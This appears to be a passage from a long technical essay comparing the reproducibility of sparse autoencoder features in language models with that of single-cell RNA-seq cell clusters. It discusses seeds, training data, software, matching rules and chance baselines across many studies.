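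All of these scores compare directions, and two latents with similar directions could still fire on different tokens. Leask and colleagues checked this on a pair of GPT-2 SAEs. Among latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents fired. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a study of a vision model, matched latents once by decoder direction and once by the images that activated them. The training methods ranked in the same order of consistency both times.

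### Nine runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on activations from the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The data were the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text.

Under the strict rule, two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. EleutherAI's earlier write-up reported 53% for SAEs of the same description under the same rule, so the exact figure is not very reliable. The 30% for the larger Llama dictionaries also comes from this rule.

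Paulo and Belrose plotted the cosines of the matched pairs and found two humps, one of close matches and one of pairs with little similarity. The encoder and decoder cosines were correlated, and both were usually low where the two matchings disagreed about a latent's partner. The two humps give some justification for sorting features into shared and unshared, but the division isn't clean. Pairs on which the two matchings agreed had an average similarity of only 0.72, so a good number of them must fall below the threshold to offset those near 1.

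Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, and compared every pair. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other run, independently of the rest, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸). So latents must differ widely in how likely they are to recur, which Gerasimov and colleagues later confirmed with 96 runs on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose also found that the proportion of unmatched latents fell slowly as they added runs, and that a curve levelling off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that continued towards zero. This is an extrapolation from nine runs, but it gives little reason to expect that a few more would find all the missing features.

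Rare firing explains some of the unmatched latents. The latents that fired least often tended to be found in only one run, and the most frequent ones had counterparts in every other run. But the relationship reverses in the middle of the range, where many unmatched latents fired more often than those found in every run.

Losing the unmatched latents would matter little if they were uninterpretable, so Paulo and Belrose tested how well latents could be explained. They gave a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 examples of text that activated a latent and had it write a short explanation. The model then used the explanation to distinguish 100 passages that activated the latent from 100 that did not. The average latent scored 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, so the recurring features do seem to be more interpretable, but many latents found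 in a single run also had good explanations. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters embedded in longer words. By contrast, both runs had a latent for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes", with a similarity of 0.97.

To make the contrast vivid, Paulo and Belrose chose these examples from unmatched pairs that scored high in the first SAE and low in the second. The examples show that a run can miss an interpretable feature, but not how often this happens.

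Longer training raised the overlap, while a larger dictionary or more active latents per token lowered it. The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers of the model and lower in the earliest layers and the last. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar levels of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence in general to the loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). They suggest that TopK makes this worse because a tiny change in the weights can abruptly alter which latents are in the top k.

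### The earlier figure of over 90%

Before this work, published evidence suggested that SAE features were replicable. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reported that ordinary ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds learned similar features. Leask and colleagues found that, between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a nearest neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

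Paulo and Belrose attribute the gap to these SAEs being smaller than theirs and using ReLU. Their own GPT-2 comparison supports the ReLU explanation. The size explanation is less clear, since Braun and colleagues began with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia SAEs, although only about 26,000 were still alive at the end of training in the SAE they examined. Leask and colleagues also used a looser rule for a match, which required only the decoders to match.

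Braun and colleagues found that even ReLU SAEs learned quite different features from one seed to the next when trained only to preserve the language model's final output, and not to reconstruct the activations. When the team also trained the SAEs to preserve the activations in later layers, the features were similar across seeds again. Apparently many sets of features can lead to the same output, and the extra requirement rules most of them out.

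### A mean similarity of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew a much more optimistic conclusion. They argue that researchers can achieve consistent features with suitable design choices and should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction error. Their measure has a long name, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of n latents each, it is the average similarity after one-to-one matching:

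PW-MCC = (1/n) × max over pairings π of Σ_i |cos(a_i, b_π(i))|

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is a mean cosine between decoder vectors, not a correlation between latents' activations. *Beyond SAEs* instead uses MCC for a correlation between activations, and calls the mean cosine DCS. The mean cosine here uses absolute values, so a vector and its exact opposite count as a perfect match. This convention comes from methods whose components can be positive or negative. It fits SAEs less well, because a latent that can only add its vector cannot replace one that adds the opposite vector.

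Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on Pythia 160M, each with 16,384 latents and three seeds. TopK had the highest PW-MCC, at 0.82, and a variant that applies TopK's limit to a whole batch of tokens scored 0.77. Gated SAEs scored 0.74, JumpReLU 0.49 and ordinary ReLU 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and two seeds, TopK scored 0.79, JumpReLU 0.74 and ReLU 0.57.

These are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each kind of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, the best TopK setting had 20 active latents, the fewest they tried, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that more active latents mean less overlap. The best ReLU setting used the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher.

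Similarity varied widely around these averages. In the TopK SAEs, matched features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51, while the 33 most frequent had a mean of 0.96. Song and colleagues also had a language model compare written explanations of matched features and rate their similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. This supports the basic assumption that features with similar directions have similar meanings. However, the test used 20 pairs from each band of similarity, and the top band is too broad to show whether pairs at 0.6 are as close in meaning as pairs at 0.95.

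Two dictionaries can have a mean cosine of 0.80 even if only 42% of their feature pairs reach the threshold of 0.7. This would happen if, for example, 42% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the other 58% had 0.67. A pair just below 0.7 contributes almost as much to the mean as a pair just above it, but is not counted in the 42%.

The published details suggest that this is only part of the explanation, and that Song and colleagues' dictionaries probably did agree more than Paulo and Belrose's. About 83% of Song and colleagues' matched TopK pairs had cosines above 0.58. For the overall mean to reach 0.82, those pairs must average nearly 0.9, and more than half of all pairs must exceed 0.7. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 where they did not, so the overall average must lie between the two, well below 0.80.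 Those averages seem to combine encoder and decoder cosines, so the decoder average alone might be somewhat higher.

| | Leask and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small | Pythia 160M | Pythia 160M |
| Site | Residual stream, layer 8 | MLP, layer 6 | Residual stream, layer 8 |
| SAE type | ReLU | TopK | TopK, 20 active |
| Latents | 768 to 98,304 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
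| Training tokens | 300 million | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Score | Nearest decoder cosine above 0.7 | Both matchings agree, both cosines at least 0.7 | Mean decoder cosine, one-to-one |
| Result | 94% | 42% | 0.82 |

Both Pythia studies used the same language model, but one trained its autoencoders on the residual stream and the other on an MLP's output. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and an MLP's output is one such addition. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents and tuned the sparsity for consistency, either of which could raise agreement. They trained on a sixteenth as many tokens, which would normally lower it. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so the contribution of each is unknown.

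Both results come from TopK SAEs, so architecture cannot explain the difference between them. The 2025 version of Song and colleagues' paper attributed the 30% overlap to standard SAEs, which made it seem that a different architecture would increase the overlap. The figure came from TopK SAEs on Llama, and the revised version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), drops the attribution.

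Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable than TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse by a wide margin. Dead latents may explain the disagreement. Song and colleagues' ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries on Pythia contained many latents that almost never fired, which lower the average consistency of the whole dictionary. If the GPT-2 dictionaries had few such latents, the ranking could reverse. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* filters out latents that look collapsed, which seems sensible for a study of features, as long as the paper also reports how many it removed.

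The revised paper is also more cautious in acknowledging that TopK is not the best choice for every purpose and that a consistent feature can still give a misleading account of what the model does. It recommends that anyone designing or publishing SAEs for others to use train two or three and report their PW-MCC, but accepts that someone doing a one-off study may reasonably use the compute elsewhere and list the omission as a limitation. That seems reasonable, since the extra work is mostly one or two more training runs.

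### What random dictionaries score

An AUROC has a chance level of 0.5, though random genes often score higher. The chance level of a matched cosine is harder to guess because it depends on the size of the vectors and the number of candidates. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine typically around 1/√d. For Pythia 160M, where d is 768, that is about 0.04. But matching picks the best of many candidates, and the best of N random directions has a cosine of very roughly

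√(2 ln N / d)

With 16,384 candidates, the PW-MCC expected by chance is about 0.16, so 0.82 is far above chance. Reaching 0.7 by chance is practically impossible at this size, so counting the fraction of shared features has an advantage over averaging similarities, because its chance level is close to zero.

The same cosine can mean different things in different models. *Research update: sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, an early study, compared dictionaries of different sizes from a small language model. The best cosines had peaks near 0.3 and 1, and the lower group was distributed like random vectors. Paulo and Belrose's mismatched pairs also averaged about 0.33, but in 768 dimensions that is roughly twice the chance level, so those latents have something in common even if they do not represent the same feature. Part of this similarity may arise because activations are not spread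 evenly in all directions, which makes any two vectors learned from them more alike than two drawn at random.

How a researcher defines chance matters just as much. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, generates two random dictionaries of the right size and matches them the same way as the real ones. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) keeps its usual search over time but draws the candidates at random instead of by decoder similarity. This gives a baseline of 0.034, so its matched cosine of 0.724 is about 21 times chance. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu reports almost the same cosine, 0.73, but it is only 2.44 times chance because the baseline is the best match among random vectors and the model has only 128 dimensions.

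Liu's 2026 study used these baselines to track agreement during training in SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The SAEs' reconstructions stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at 0.73. Stopping when the reconstruction error flattened, a natural choice, would have given good reconstructions but an essentially arbitrary set of directions.

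Liu saw the same separation in three Pythia models. In the largest, Pythia 410M, dictionaries of every size tested eventually reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. That multiple is higher than 2.44, but chance is much lower in 1,024 dimensions, at most about 0.13 for dictionaries of these sizes, so the cosines can't be much above 0.6. Comparing results across models therefore requires both the raw score and the multiple of chance.

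High agreement early in training can also be spurious. When Liu reset dead latents during training, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, which would be among the highest consistency scores in the literature, but then decayed below the level of SAEs trained without resets.

A companion study, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the decoder vectors more similar, but agreement in when the latents fired and how they affected the model lagged behind. Undertraining could therefore cause low agreement in any SAE study, even one with a flat reconstruction curve. It is unlikely to fully explain the low agreement in Paulo and Belrose's study, because they trained on 8 billion tokens and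 many of their matched pairs were nearly identical.

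## What is held fixed and what is changed between two runs

Paulo and Belrose changed only the SAE's starting weights between runs, so the best-known test of feature dictionaries is about the mildest repetition possible. Almost everything changed at once in the best-known test of cell types, because Crow and colleagues compared interneuron lists from studies with different animals, sequencing chemistry, laboratories and ways of defining a subtype.

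A researcher can repeat an analysis by changing only the random seed, drawing a new sample of the same data, or switching to a different source of data, such as other text or another sequencing chemistry. They can also keep the data and change the procedure, or study a different animal, donor or trained network. If changing only the seed produces disagreement, that counts against the method, since the brain or network is the same. A different laboratory can also repeat the whole study, but disagreement is then much harder to diagnose because most of these other things have usually changed too.

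### The same cells with a new seed

Cell clustering has random steps too. The Louvain algorithm and its successor, Leiden, move cells from group to group in a random order, and a different order can produce different groups. Rich, Moses and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, measured the effect on a standard dataset of blood cells. They scored the agreement between two clusterings with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which looks at every pair of cells and checks whether both clusterings treat the pair alike, either putting the two cells together or keeping them apart:

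ARI = (fraction of pairs treated alike − fraction expected by chance) / (1 − fraction expected by chance)

Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. When only the Louvain seed changed, the ARI was 0.96.

The ARI gives little weight to small clusters, so a score of 0.96 does not necessarily show much better agreement than the 42% of features that two SAEs share. Suppose a first run divides 10,000 cells into clusters of 5,000, 4,950 and 50, and a second run merges the 50 into the 4,950. One of the three clusters has disappeared, yet the ARI is 0.99, because few pairs of cells involve the missing cluster. An ARI of 0.96 could mean that some cells near a border changed sides, or that several rare clusters vanished. The score also covers only clustering, which is the last random step. The earlier search for each cell's nearest neighbours is random in one of the packages that Rich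 and colleagues tested, and a new seed there changed the neighbourhoods somewhat.

Kim, Park and colleagues developed a stricter test, *scICE* (2025), of which clusterings stay consistent when the seed changes. It runs Leiden many times and measures how far each cell stays grouped with the same cells from run to run. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *scICER* that the resulting score, the inconsistency coefficient, is 1 divided by the expected similarity between two runs. Their default cut-off is 1.005, so a clustering passes only if the similarity is at least about 0.995.

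AlphaGalileo's press release *Scientists Tackle Single-Cell Data’s “Reliability Crisis” with New Tool ‘scICE’* reports that about two-thirds of "existing analyses" across 48 real and simulated datasets were unstable. The benchmark covers every number of clusters from 2 to 20 on each dataset, so the figure is probably a share of the settings tested rather than of published taxonomies. It doesn't contradict the ARI of 0.96, because a clustering with a few per cent of disagreement could easily fail a cut-off this strict, although the two scores are on different scales.

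Yu and colleagues rebuilt the tool in a different programming language and ran both versions on the same 48 datasets. The two versions gave the same best number of clusters for 44 datasets, but identical lists of stable cluster numbers for only 23. Whether a borderline clustering counts as stable therefore depends partly on the software that tests it. Stability also depended on how the team prepared the data and built the graph of neighbouring cells. In two datasets, the stable solution merged known subtypes of T cells, which separated when the team reclustered the merged group.

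Seeds seem to matter most when an analyst asks for more clusters than the data support. *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis* compares Leiden runs with five seeds on data that record which stretches of DNA are accessible in each cell. The number of clusters usually stayed the same, but in simple datasets a higher resolution made the results more variable because the algorithm was splitting real groups at random. In *Mapping Gene Expression to an Interpretable Semantic Space*, 983 of 1,000 seeds gave six clusters of lung cells at a setting the researchers had chosen partly for its stability.

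The affected cells are not random either. In *Scalable localization of clustering instability for spatial transcriptomics*, Wu, Nguyen and Molloy (2026) reran seven clustering methods on 18 samples of data in which each measurement comes from a known spot in a slice of tissue. The unstable regions overlapped between methods, and clusterings were less stable where they agreed poorly with expert annotations. Because of this instability, different seeds also gave different lists of genes that distinguish one region from another.

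### The same recipe with fewer activations

Changing only the seed doesn't show whether an SAE has seen enough data for its features to stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained reference SAEs on 500 million activations and others on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million. They matched each smaller run to its reference using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

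| Percentage of features shared with the reference | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

Reconstruction quality hardly changed. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, on a scale where 1 means no harm and 0 means as much harm as deleting the activation. For Gemma's BatchTopK SAEs, training on 5 million activations instead of 500 million lowered the score by an average of 0.007, and training on 50 million lowered it by 0.002. An SAE can thus reconstruct activations almost as well as the reference while sharing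 2% of its features. Liu also found that reconstruction settled long before the directions did during training.

The rise from 2% to 29% measures agreement with a single reference run, so it doesn't by itself show progress towards a correct dictionary. The study lacks a second 500-million run from a new seed, which would show the highest agreement to expect. If two such runs shared 35% of their features, 29% would be nearly as good as possible, but if they shared 80%, the SAE would need much more data.

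It is also unclear whether the length of training changed between the runs. Ghosh and colleagues say that they held the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation once. At their batch size of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, while one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000. Unless the smaller runs reused activations, they were also 10 to 100 times shorter, and the table mixes the effect of less data with that of less training.

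The paper includes a theorem about when more data should make the dictionaries more alike. Both runs must have the same objective, and their samples must be large enough to represent it. Training must come close to the best possible solution, and that solution must be identifiable, meaning unique apart from the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose's runs had identical data, but changing the seed still changed the dictionary, which would not have happened if training had reached a unique best solution. So at 8 billion tokens, either training stopped short of the best solution or there was more than one, and a larger sample would not by itself fix the second problem.

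### Other text and other software

Changing the training text has a larger effect than changing the seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports on 73 SAEs, most of them trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and counts a feature as matched if the nearest decoder vector in the other SAE is close enough to its own. With 12,288 latents, about 55% of features matched when only the seed changed. When only the text changed, 6% to 29% matched.

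The lowest figure came from comparing TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple stories, with RedPajama, a large web collection. This is not very surprising, because an SAE trained on simple stories would not be expected to learn a latent for legal citations, just as a taxonomy of the cortex would not be expected to include the cell types of the hypothalamus. This explanation works less well for RedPajama and the Pile, which are both broad collections of text but whose dictionaries shared just 29%. The post reports rates of up to 83% for new seeds, but only for smaller dictionaries, so 55% is the right comparison. One-to-one matching might lower all of these figures.

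A feature list therefore describes a model's activity on certain text. A concept that the model represents well may be missing from the list because of the text used.

Studies in both fields have changed the procedure between runs, in roughly parallel ways. In the GPT-2 experiments, 43% to 60% of features matched when the type of SAE changed, and 33% to 56% matched when the number of active latents changed. Rich and colleagues compared Seurat and Scanpy, the two most popular packages for analyzing cell data, which researchers often treat as interchangeable. With identical inputs and matched settings, the packages' versions of Leiden agreed exactly, but their versions of Louvain agreed with an ARI of 0.85, lower than the 0.96 between seeds. When each package used its default settings from start to finish, the ARI dropped to 0.53.

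Much of this drop began before clustering. By default, the two packages choose highly variable genes differently, and their lists had a Jaccard index of 0.22, meaning that 22% of all the genes listed appeared on both lists. For comparison, Rich and colleagues discarded part of the data and reran the analysis. For most steps, switching packages changed the results about as much as discarding 95% of the sequencing reads or three-quarters of the cells.

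### Another person, another network

The changes described so far are to the analysis or its data. A cell type should also recur in other people, and we might expect a feature that reflects how language works to recur in other language models.

*A peri-tumoral TREM2-high myeloid state, myeloid continuum polarization, and white matter disconnection* tests whether clusters of immune cells from patients with glioma, a brain tumour, recur when the set of patients changes. The researchers found six clusters, then drew new sets of patients from the original group 500 times. Each cluster's mean Jaccard index, which here measures overlap in membership, was between 0.78 and 0.88, above the conventional threshold of 0.75. Across ten seeds, the whole clustering had a mean ARI of 0.89. Because the Jaccard scores are for single clusters and the ARI is for the whole clustering, comparing them doesn't show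 that changing the patients affects the result more than changing the seed.

Resampling makes patients look more alike than they are. Drawing patients with replacement leaves out about 37% of them on average and adds no new ones. This can reveal that a cluster depends on a few unusual patients, but it cannot show that the cluster would appear in patients at another hospital or in healthy people.

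Two donors can have the same cell types in very different proportions. Proportions are also harder to compare than types, because the experiment alters them. Johansen and colleagues, for example, sorted their nuclei to reach a set share of neurons, so that share can't be used to infer much about the donors. A slightly different cut through the tissue can also change the proportions. MetaNeighbor is designed to be insensitive to such differences, which helps in matching types but means that a high score is no evidence of similar proportions.

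The usual comparison of decoder vectors doesn't work for feature dictionaries from different trained networks. Each network has its own internal coordinates, so a direction in one has no particular meaning in another, and their activation vectors may differ in length. Researchers can instead feed both networks the same text and see which latents fire together.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, did this with Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M. Pythia is a transformer, the usual design for language models, while Mamba passes information along the text in a running state. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models and recorded each latent's activations on 1 million tokens. Each Pythia latent's score is its correlation with the best-matching latent anywhere in the other model:

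score_i = max over j of corr(u_i, v_j)

Here u_i lists latent i's activations on those tokens, and v_j lists the activations of latent j in the other model on the same tokens. To isolate the effect of the architecture, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

| What changed | Mean best correlation, ReLU SAEs | Mean best correlation, TopK SAEs |
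|---|---|---|
| SAE seed | 0.806 | 0.726 |
| Language model's seed | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Architecture | 0.681 | 0.643 |

For ReLU SAEs, a matching random baseline almost never averaged above 0.196, so most features have a recognisable counterpart even across architectures. More strikingly, the correlation falls little down each column. With ReLU SAEs, retraining only the SAE lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.81. Training a new language model lowers it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture by another 0.04. These drops need not add up, since each score is a maximum over many candidates, but much of the apparent difference between two networks also appears between two analyses of the same network. Researchers who compared Pythia with Mamba without the seed control could easily attribute that difference to the architecture.

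Simple features tend to score higher. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features, and those that respond to a single token tended to match best across models. Two latents for a broad theme can fire on the same kinds of passage but with different strengths, which lowers their correlation. The average score also depends on which model's features are used as the starting point. It is 0.74 when searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's features and 0.68 in the other direction, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba having a larger share of simple features.

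In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether features have similar relationships to one another in different models. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their counterparts in the other should be too. They paired features by correlated firing, then compared the geometry of the models' decoder vectors using measures that ignore rotation. In pairs of models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, the middle layers were much more similar than with random pairings.

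Before scoring, Lan and colleagues dropped feature pairs that fired mostly on punctuation or spacing and kept only pairs whose top tokens shared a keyword. In the main results they also removed cases where several features had the same partner. This filtering makes sense for studying how matching features are arranged, but the resulting similarity scores don't measure how many features recur.

### Runs that share a starting point

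All these comparisons assume that the two runs are independent except for what is deliberately held fixed. The Gemma Scope SAEs violate this assumption because they all started from the same seed.

If two SAEs of the same size, trained on neighbouring layers of one model, start from the same weights, latent 500 begins as the same vector in both. The two layers have similar activations, since each layer only adds to a running total, so training pushes the two copies in similar directions and they may well end up close together. A researcher who matches the two SAEs will then find a feature that seems to persist from one layer to the next. It may in fact persist, but with a different seed for the second SAE, latent 500 might have ended up somewhere else and the feature might have had no match. Retraining one of the SAEs from a new seed would show how much of the agreement remains without the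 shared starting weights.

The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues may have the same problem. They list what they held fixed between runs but don't mention the seed. They give three examples of matched latents from ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million activations, and in two of them the matched latents have the same number, 2782 in one and 1507 in the other. With at least 16,384 latents, an arbitrary pair would have the same number less than once in 16,000 times, so the runs almost certainly started from the same weights.

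Both matchings paired the two copies of latent 2782, although their directions have little in common (mean cosine below 0.2). The pairing seems to reflect their shared initialization more than a shared feature. If other pairs are like this, a shared initialization inflates the measured overlap. The GPT-2 comparison of RedPajama with the Pile also used one seed for both, so SAEs with independent seeds would then have even less in common than the 29% found there.

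Shared assumptions can also create false agreement between cell taxonomies. The mouse and primate "Sncg" labels seemed to match because researchers had followed the same naming rule, but the labels referred to different cells.

### The six kinds side by side

The GPT-2 percentages in this table come from *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, and the patient figures from the glioma study.

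| What changes | Cell clusters | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | ARI 0.96 for Louvain on one blood dataset (Rich and colleagues) | 42% shared, Pythia 160M (Paulo and Belrose); 55% by nearest neighbour, GPT-2 |
| Sample of the same data | Keeping a quarter of the cells alters most steps about as much as changing package (Rich and colleagues) | 2% shared with the reference at 5 million activations, 29% at 50 million, Gemma 2 2B (Ghosh and colleagues) |
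| Source of the data | Another chemistry, or nuclei instead of whole cells | 6% to 29% with other text, GPT-2 |
| Procedure | ARI 0.85 between two versions of Louvain, 0.53 between two packages' defaults (Rich and colleagues) | 43% to 60% with another type of SAE, GPT-2 |
| Individual | Jaccard 0.78 to 0.88 when resampling patients | Mean correlation 0.73 with a retrained Pythia, 0.68 with Mamba (Wang and colleagues) |
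| Laboratory | 24 of 45 interneuron labels matched (Crow and colleagues) | Would need two teams' SAEs for the same layer of one model |

Comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing the headline figures because the kind of repetition is the same, but the units of measurement still differ. For cells, the units also differ within the column. Two clusterings of one dataset contain the same cells, so a researcher can compare their membership directly. But sequencing destroys the cell, so two laboratories can never cluster the same one and have to use an indirect test such as MetaNeighbor. Interpretability researchers avoid this problem because they can run any text through any number of models.

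### Two cut-offs of 0.7

Both fields happen to treat 0.7 as a good score. The Gillis lab considers an AUROC of 0.7 strong when MetaNeighbor compares a cluster with its closest alternative, while Paulo and Belrose count two latents as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

An AUROC of 0.7 means that a randomly chosen cell from the right cluster outranks one from the rival cluster 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the votes in both clusters follow bell curves of equal width, their centres are only about 0.74 standard deviations apart, so the curves overlap heavily. A cosine of 0.7 measures only how close two vectors are in direction, without comparing them to a rival or accounting for spread.

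No formula converts between cosine similarity and AUROC, and the two can disagree in either direction. Two neighbouring clusters may have average expression profiles with cosines of 0.99 and 0.98 to the training cluster's, while their cells vary so much that the AUROC between them is close to 0.5. Conversely, a latent whose best match has a cosine of 0.5 fails the cut-off, even if every other candidate is below 0.1 and its counterpart is clear.

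The 53% for interneuron labels didn't depend on a cut-off of 0.7. Crow and colleagues mostly looked for each label's counterpart, and they accepted mutual best matches without a minimum score. Paulo and Belrose also required the counterpart to be close, and Ghosh and colleagues show how much that requirement matters. In their 50-million BatchTopK run on Gemma, the encoder and decoder matchings between the same two dictionaries gave the same counterpart for 83% of latents, but only 29% also passed the cosine test. A shared seed may have raised both figures.

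The 53% and 30% figures cannot be compared because they are based on different kinds of repetition and different definitions of a match. They are not evidence that either field's units replicate better.

### One score for both fields

A fair comparison would score clusters and latents by what they pick out. This is easy for a change of seed, because the method Wang and colleagues used for latents also works for clusters. The researcher represents each cluster as a list with a 1 for each cell inside it and a 0 for each cell outside, correlates this list with the list for every cluster in the second run, and keeps the highest correlation.

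In the earlier example, where a cluster of 50 cells was merged into one of 4,950 cells, the three clusters of the first run would score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.07. Their average is 0.69, although the ARI was 0.99. The average gives rare and common clusters equal weight, just as an SAE comparison gives every latent equal weight, so researchers could compare it with the 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found for SAE seeds. The two measures would still differ because a latent has a strength as well as an on or off state, but recording only whether each latent fires would remove that difference.

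The AUROC is the more natural choice for comparisons across laboratories, where no two datasets contain the same cells, and it can be adapted to latents. For a latent in one SAE and its candidate match in another, the AUROC is the probability that the candidate's activation is higher on a random token where the first latent fires than on a random token where it doesn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose the first latent fires on ten tokens, and the candidate fires on six of these and nowhere else. Those six rank above every token outside the ten, and the other four tie with the outside tokens at zero, so the AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

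The candidate misses four tokens in ten and still scores 0.8, partly because almost all text is irrelevant to any one latent and easy to reject. MetaNeighbor had the same weakness when the comparison group contained cells that were easily told apart from the target. The same remedy should work here, which is to compare only against tokens that activate the closest rival latent. A latent for adverbs of frequency would then have to distinguish "often" from "quickly", not just from a comma.

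## How agreement falls as categories become finer

Resolution is how finely an analysis divides its data. For cells, it is the number of clusters, which the analyst adjusts with a setting such as k or Louvain's resolution parameter. For a dictionary, it is the number of latents, which the researcher fixes before training. As resolution increases, each category becomes more similar to its closest alternative. A taxonomy that lists only neurons and other cells has two very different groups, while one that lists several kinds of *Pvalb* interneuron has groups that are nearly the same.

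Every cell already has a label, so a finer clustering can only divide or redraw the existing groups, but a larger dictionary can also add latents for things that a smaller one left out. In a TopK SAE with m latents, the average latent fires on a fraction k/m of tokens. With k fixed, quadrupling the dictionary makes the average latent fire a quarter as often.

### Seven datasets from the motor cortex

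The most detailed evidence on cells comes from *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* (2021). Its team collected nine datasets from this region, which helps control movement. Seven of them measured RNA, in a total of 526,373 cells and nuclei. The SMART-Seq method read more than a million fragments per cell but covered only about 6,300 cells per dataset, while the newer 10x chemistry counted several thousand RNA molecules in each of more than 175,000 nuclei. The other two recorded DNA methylation (chemical marks that help regulate genes) and open chromatin (stretches of DNA that are accessible in a cell).

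The team first clustered the seven RNA datasets jointly, which gave 116 types: 59 of inhibitory neurons, 31 of excitatory neurons and 26 of other cells. Of these, 86 appeared in all seven datasets. The other 30 were either non-neuronal types that were undersampled in many of the datasets or extremely rare types, with less than 0.01% of the cells.

Joint clustering gives all the datasets a common set of labels, which makes a type's appearance in every dataset weaker evidence that it replicates. So the team also clustered each dataset separately and compared the results with MetaNeighbor. They found 70 clusters with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least two datasets. These clusters came from the separate clusterings, so they should not be counted as 70 of the 116 types. Two of seven datasets is also a lenient threshold, although most clusters had reciprocal best matches in all seven.

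Agreement fell as the number of clusters rose. The median score was above 0.8 for fewer than 50 clusters and around 0.7 for 50 to 120. In the same study's comparison of three widely used software packages, replicability was lower when the cells were divided into 30 or more clusters.

A median of 0.7 is low compared with the whole-brain atlases' scores of over 0.95 for clusters tested against all other cells. The motor cortex scores therefore probably come from testing clusters against close competitors. Some of the decline is expected on such a score, because arbitrary splits pull it towards 0.5. The lower median shows that fine clusters are hard to tell apart in another dataset, but the broader groups containing them may still recur.

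Changing the sequencing method made little difference to most types. The team linked similar cells from four datasets into a network and found clusters in it, then repeated this using only links between cells sequenced by different methods. Most neuron types were nearly as stable the second time. The main exceptions were *Pvalb* interneurons and a group of excitatory neurons in the deepest layer of the cortex. Changing what was measured had a larger effect. The methylation data alone gave 42 types, and the open chromatin data alone gave 33. When the team combined these data with the RNA data, two computational methods each found 56 types.

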